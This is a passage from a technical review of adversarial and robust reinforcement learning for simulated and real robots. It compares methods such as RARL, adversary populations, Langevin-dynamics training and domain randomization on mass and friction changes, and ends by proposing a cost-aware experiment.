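*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) introduced the oldest of these methods, RARL, which trains a policy against an adversary that pushes on chosen points of the robot's body instead of disturbing its actions. RARL has no α; the designer limits the size of the forces instead. The adversary pushes on the foot of Hopper, both feet of Walker2d, and both feet and the torso of HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner. Training alternates between updating the policy against a fixed adversary for a while and updating the adversary against the fixed policy.

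Pinto and colleagues trained 50 policies per task from different random seeds. The baseline used the same algorithm, TRPO (a predecessor of PPO), without an adversary. They then tested the policies after changing the torso's mass, the friction, or both. The RARL policies kept a higher reward over most of the range, while the baseline's reward fell sharply once friction differed from its training value. On unchanged robots, the best RARL and baseline policies earned similar rewards, with 5,444 for RARL and 5,093 for the baseline on HalfCheetah, and 3,590 and 3,614 on Hopper.

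The friction result provides little evidence about PR or NR training, because this adversary can apply forces that no motor can. When Hopper's foot was on the ground, the adversary learned to reduce friction by pulling against gravity. In the earlier example, a foot that carries 100 newtons on a floor with a friction coefficient of 0.8 slips when the sideways push exceeds 80 newtons. An upward pull of 62.5 newtons leaves 37.5 newtons on the floor, so the foot slips at 30 newtons, as it would on a floor with a coefficient of 0.3. The pull also carries the weight that the floor no longer supports, so the robot neither sinks nor rises.

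These tests compared RARL only with training without any disturbance, so they don't show whether the forces had to be adversarial or whether random ones would have worked as well.

### Overrides and blends on unseen masses

Tessler and colleagues tested PR and NR policies on robots with masses absent from training, and also under random noise, where a randomly drawn action replaces the policy's action with a set probability. The noise test is a PR-MDP in which the override is random instead of adversarial, so the PR policies had trained for a harder version of it. Neither the PR nor the NR policies had trained for a changed mass.

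In most tasks, both the NR and PR versions beat ordinary DDPG. Tessler and colleagues had expected NR training to suit changed mass and PR training to suit sudden pushes, but the PR version did better with changed mass on Hopper, though not on every robot. The PR-MDP's guarantee can't explain this, because its uncertainty set contains no robot with a lasting change of mass. More likely, the PR policies were better overall, perhaps because the overrides made the robots explore more.

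Hopper's scores are also biased upward, because Tessler and colleagues tuned each version on that robot's changed masses, choosing from 60 combinations of settings. Even if all 60 were equally good, the best would score about 2.3 standard errors above the average by chance. The other robots give a fairer test because they were run with the settings chosen for Hopper.

### One adversary or several

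The main challenge to these results came from Vinitsky and colleagues in 2020. Their adversary adds an error of up to 0.25 to each motor's command. They compared PPO without an adversary, with one adversary, and with populations of three or five. With a population, the program picks one adversary at random for each whole episode.

The first set of tests, which was also used to choose the training settings, scaled the torso's mass and all friction coefficients. On Hopper, both were scaled by 0.7 to 1.3. On HalfCheetah and Ant, mass was scaled by 0.5 to 1.5 and friction by 0.1 to 0.9. The second set was held out and has eight tests per robot, each giving some body parts the highest friction in the range and the rest the lowest. Another baseline used domain randomization, which means training in simulators with randomly drawn parameters. Its mass and friction values came from the ranges in the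 first set, so it had trained on the same conditions that set tests.

The table gives average rewards over ten seeds.

| Robot and test | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, mass and friction | 1,182 | 1,094 | 2,039 | 2,021 | 2,662 |
| Hopper, friction by part | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah, mass and friction | 5,659 | 5,593 | 5,912 | 6,323 | 3,864 |
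| HalfCheetah, friction by part | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant, mass and friction | 6,336 | 6,349 | 6,432 | 6,438 | 6,743 |
| Ant, friction by part | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

A single adversary made almost no difference in three of the six rows and lowered the score by 7 per cent in a fourth. It helped on Hopper and Ant in the tests that changed friction by part. The populations of adversaries beat ordinary PPO in every row, but the gain was large only on Hopper. On Ant, the gain was 2 per cent when mass and friction both changed, and five adversaries did no better than one in the friction tests.

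In Hopper's friction tests, policies trained with three adversaries nearly match domain randomization on average, but the average in the table is misleading for a designer who cares about the worst case. In five of the eight tests, these policies scored between 2,080 and 2,240, well above domain randomization. In the other three they scored about 600, barely more than PPO's 550 to 560, while domain randomization never fell below 1,560. All three failures had low floor friction, but one of the successes did too, which makes a simple physical explanation difficult.

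### Why a single adversary teaches the wrong lesson

Vinitsky and colleagues explain the result with their wind example, in which the robot keeps pushing against a wind that has stopped. Letting the single adversary randomise does not fix this, because it draws each step's action independently from a normal distribution. The wind is still predictable if the spread is small, so the robot still leans into it, while gusts from the north and south cancel if the spread is large. At 50 steps a second, the average of independent gusts with a standard deviation of 1 has a standard deviation of about 0.14 over one second, so the robot learns that it can almost ignore them. Neither case prepares it for a strong wind that may come from either side and then blow for the whole run. Training against a population of adversaries can, because one may push from the north and another from the south, and the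 robot does not know in advance which one it will face.

A wrong mass, like the steady wind, lasts for the whole run. That may be why the populations of adversaries helped, although Vinitsky and colleagues say they have no compelling theoretical explanation. They suggest two other possible reasons. Several adversaries may approximate the random strategies that an equilibrium requires, or having several may just make it more likely that at least one is strong.

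An experiment that swapped adversaries between training runs supports the idea that training against a single adversary had gone wrong. Policies trained against one adversary scored well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while policies trained against three generally held up against all of them. The single-adversary policies were therefore not robust even to disturbed actions. Their poor results on changed mass are evidence against that way of training more than against the claim that action robustness carries over to changed parameters. Testing that claim would have required an action-robust policy.

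In Hopper's friction tests, the reward rose as the number of adversaries increased to three, then generally declined up to the maximum of eleven. The total amount of experience was the same for every population size, so each adversary in a larger population received less training.

### Training against the worst few

Training a policy against a population of adversaries also uses time on those that do little harm. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding*, Dong, Hsu and colleagues (2023) keep a group of adversaries, score them all in each round, and train only the k most damaging. The policy then learns from its average performance against those k. With k = 1, the policy would train against only the worst adversary, which may represent something that never happens in practice.

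The adversaries in the herd apply external forces, as in RARL, so the results are again indirect evidence about action robustness. Training used TRPO and ten seeds on Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d, and the tests varied mass and friction together. Training with the herd clearly beat RARL, a population of adversaries and ordinary training on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and was competitive on Walker2d.

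They also froze each policy and trained new adversaries against it. Their figures imply that the policies kept these shares of their own undisturbed return:

| Robot | No adversary | One (RARL) | Population | Worst k of a herd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 54% | 68% | 83% | 88% |
| HalfCheetah | 21% | 26% | 32% | 60% |
| Walker2d | 42% | 40% | 79% | 81% |

The population's 79 per cent on Walker2d is unimpressive because its undisturbed return there was already low, at 0.43 on a normalised scale compared with 0.85 for ordinary training. A mass test can mislead in the same way if it reports only how flat the curve is and not how high the return is.

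The paper also argues that about 1/ε adversaries are enough to approximate the worst adversary with an error of ε. The theorem as printed gives a lower bound on that number, so many more could be needed, and the case for using a herd therefore depends on the experiments.

### Whether the disturbance has to be hostile

Kamalaruban, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics*, kept a single NR adversary at α = 0.1 and changed how the networks learn. At each gradient step, their method also adds a small amount of random noise to both players' weights, and the noise shrinks as training goes on.

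A toy game illustrates the purpose. The agent picks x, the adversary picks y, both between −2 and 2, and the agent's score is

x²y² − xy

The agent can guarantee itself a score of 0 by playing x = 0, and no more. Both players' slopes are also zero wherever xy = 0.5, where the score is −0.25. At such a point, the agent's x is the worst possible choice against that y, but a gradient step doesn't change it. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that idealised gradient training ends at one of these points if xy starts above 0.5. With random noise added, the players drift back towards the equilibrium on average.

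"Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Training with Langevin Dynamics" trained DDPG policies on eight simulated tasks with five seeds each, then tested them with changed mass and friction and no adversary. Adding random noise to the gradient updates gave better results than ordinary gradient training against the same kind of adversary. The noisy updates also worked on the inverted pendulum, where the PR (probabilistic action-robust) version of Tessler and colleagues had failed. Some of the improvement may come from tuning, since the new method had 24 combinations of noise settings to choose from on each robot and the baseline had six.

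Kamalaruban and colleagues also trained policies without an adversary, using only random noise added to the gradient steps. These policies did as well as, or better than, policies trained by ordinary gradient steps against an adversary. Robustness to changed mass can therefore come from the learning algorithm, without any worst case in the objective. If the robust method also explores differently, as in the 2019 tests, a comparison cannot show that the adversary caused the robustness.

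Robots that have to leave the simulator often train with random disturbances instead. According to Cha and colleagues, policies trained with the older method, random force injection, transfer to real robots about as well as those trained with domain randomization. Their own 2025 method for TOCABI, a humanoid 180 cm tall, makes the disturbance depend on the robot's state. In each episode, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units computes torque errors from the robot's current state. Its weights are drawn at random when the episode starts and are never trained to make the robot perform worse. During training, the policy's critic receives the torque errors as input, which helps it distinguish the effects of a poor action from those of the disturbance.

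The rule that generates the disturbance stays fixed within an episode and changes between episodes, as it does with a population of adversaries. Cha and colleagues tested the policies with parameters outside the usual ranges, unseen ground friction, rough terrain and modified dynamics. They report that the policies were more robust than those from existing methods, both in simulation and on the real robot. Policies that output target angles and those that output torques both transferred without further training.

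None of this bounds the worst case. If each of TOCABI's twelve leg joints is equally likely to receive a helpful or a harmful error, all twelve errors are harmful at a given instant with probability 1 in 4,096, but an adversary can make them all harmful at every step. Nie and colleagues found that hostile errors also did much more damage in practice than random errors of the same size when they attacked Walker2d with both. Random perturbations are a reasonable choice for moving a policy from a simulator to a real robot, but they do not support a claim of robust feasibility.

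### Training on the parameter itself

If the designer knows which parameter will change, an alternative is to vary it in training, which is called domain randomization. This can work poorly. In the HalfCheetah rows of the table of rewards, domain randomization scored 3,864 on the range it had trained on, while ordinary PPO scored 5,659. Vinitsky and colleagues found that the policy did well at low friction at the expense of performance elsewhere. Domain randomization optimises an average, so a few unusual conditions can shape the whole policy. When they moved the training range for friction from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, it became the most robust method.

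In *Combining Pessimism with Optimism for Robust and Efficient Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Curi, Bogunovic and Krause (2021) let an adversary pick the parameter. Their algorithm, RH-UCRL, is the predecessor of the cost-limited RHC-UCRL and learns a model of the dynamics in the same way. For parameter robustness, the adversary cannot react to the robot's state, so it effectively chooses a single mass. This matches a real change of mass much better than an action adversary does.

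After 200 episodes of training, RH-UCRL was tested with different robot masses. Its reward stayed nearly constant on every robot except Walker. The same kind of model-based learner, trained without an adversary, performed worse when the mass differed from normal, most visibly on HalfCheetah. Domain randomization and EPOpt, which trains on the worst fraction of randomly drawn parameters, received 1,000 episodes because they learn less from each episode.

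In one of the simplified versions, the adversary chose the mass most harmful to the current policy and did not explore. On the inverted pendulum, it quickly settled on a small mass and never changed it. Because the mass stopped varying, the agent learned to balance a pendulum of that mass but did poorly with other masses.

Curi and colleagues also trained policies against an action adversary and included AR-DDPG among the baselines. RH-UCRL mostly had the best return against newly trained adversaries. However, they tested the action-trained policies only against action attacks and the mass-trained policies only with changed masses. Running each set of policies through the other test would have directly addressed whether one kind of robustness carries over to the other.

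### Added weights on real pendulums

Lutter, Mannor and colleagues (2021) tested changed mass on hardware in *Robust Value Iteration for Continuous Control Tasks*. They used a cart that has to swing up a pole, and a Furuta pendulum, in which a motor turns a horizontal arm with a pendulum hanging from its end. In both machines the pendulum has no motor of its own. They attached small weights to the pendulum, or to the opposite end of its lever to imitate a lighter pendulum.

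Their method derives the worst disturbance from the value function V instead of training a network to find it. For an action error whose total size is at most α, the formula is

worst error = −α Bᵀ∇V / ‖Bᵀ∇V‖

Here ∇V is the slope of the value with respect to the state, and B describes how a motor command changes the state. Multiplying by Bᵀ keeps only the part of the slope that the motors can act on. With a single motor, the formula reduces to a push of size α in whichever direction lowers the value. The corresponding formula for an error in the state has no B, so an adversary that changes the state directly can also push it in directions the motors cannot.

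Training combined four adversaries, which altered the state, the action, the observation and the model parameters. The parameter adversary made changes of up to 15 per cent, which trained the policy directly for changed masses. The hardware results therefore can't be used to isolate what the action adversary contributed.

On both machines, the robust policy earned the highest reward for reaching and holding the upright position. Its best runs looked nearly the same with every weight. The other methods got worse as weight increased, including the same method without adversaries and the deep learning baselines with domain randomization. On the cart, the robust policy failed slightly more often with added weight, because play in the cart's gears made it hard to steady the pole.

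The robustness came with worse performance on the unchanged Furuta pendulum. In simulation, the state part of the reward was −37.0 with adversaries and −22.3 without them, where 0 is best. Adversaries that are safe for one training procedure can also be too strong for another. Under the same adversary limits, a variant that learned only from states reached by its own policy failed to swing the pendulum up until Lutter and colleagues tightened those limits.

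### Rewards without costs

The seven studies of adversarial training, from RARL to the pendulum experiments, all evaluate policies by reward. None sets a cost budget or counts how often a policy exceeds a torque or temperature limit after mass or friction changes. Their results therefore don't show whether a robustly feasible policy stays within its budget on a heavier robot.

Lutter and colleagues come closest, because they report the penalty for large motor commands separately from the rest of the reward. Their robust policy incurred a much higher penalty on the real Furuta pendulum than the baselines. It responded to small deviations with nearly full commands, which combined with small delays in the control loop to make the motor chatter back and forth while the pendulum balanced. About 90 per cent of its penalty arose during balancing, compared with 10 per cent for the policy trained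 without adversaries.

This is a warning for constrained control because the reward for staying upright was high during that chatter, when the motor was working hardest. A test that recorded only the upright position would have rated the policy the best on the machine, but a thermal budget might have ruled it out. However, the penalty is not a constraint, since the policy was not required to keep it below a limit.

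### A minimal sweep that would measure cost

Filling this gap does not take a large experiment. One simulated legged robot is enough, with a cost of 1 for every step on which a joint's commanded torque exceeds its thermal limit. Using the commanded torque prevents an adversary from hiding cost by weakening the executed action. Every policy should train with the same algorithm, the same budget and ten seeds. They differ only in the disturbance:

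| Disturbance in training | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| None | How far a cost limit alone carries over |
| Random torque errors, with a pattern that stays fixed for each episode | Whether the disturbance has to be hostile |
| NR adversaries, α = 0.1 | Whether protection against constant interference carries over |
| PR adversaries, α = 0.1 | Whether protection against overrides carries over |
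| Random mass and friction | What training on the parameters themselves achieves |

The NR and PR policies each need one adversary that lowers reward and another that raises cost. The random errors should be no larger than the largest change the NR adversary can make.

The test crosses four body masses with three coefficients of ground friction. Masses of 0.8, 1, 1.25 and 1.5 times normal work well because 1.25 is the limit that an NR adversary with α = 0.1 covers for a simple cart. The friction coefficients are 0.8, as in training, 0.5 and 0.3. A thirteenth condition makes the shins 10 per cent longer, a change that no policy was trained on. At 300 episodes per condition for each of the 50 policies, the test takes 195,000 episodes. If each episode lasts 20 seconds and 4,096 simulations run in parallel at real-time speed, this takes about 16 minutes.

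To avoid the selection problem in the Hopper tests of 2019, the designer should choose all training settings using other values of mass and friction, such as a mass of 1.1 and a friction coefficient of 0.6. Training a specialist policy for each of the twelve changed conditions also helps. If even the specialist exceeds the budget at 1.5 times normal mass, the motors are probably too weak, and the other policies' failures there are weak evidence about robustness.

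For every condition, the report should give the reward, the average cost, the share of episodes over budget and the results for the worst seed. It should also give each policy's reward and cost on the unchanged robot, because a policy that performs poorly in every condition can still have a flat curve.

Training new adversaries for the attacks takes the most compute. Each policy should face four attacks, an NR and a PR attack on reward and the same two on cost, so 50 policies need 200 adversaries. Attacking only three seeds per method reduces this to 60. Without the attacks, a failure on the heavier robot would be as ambiguous as the single-adversary results of Vinitsky and colleagues, because the policy may never have become robust to disturbed actions. The informative case is a policy that stays within budget under every cost attack but exceeds it at 1.25 times normal mass.
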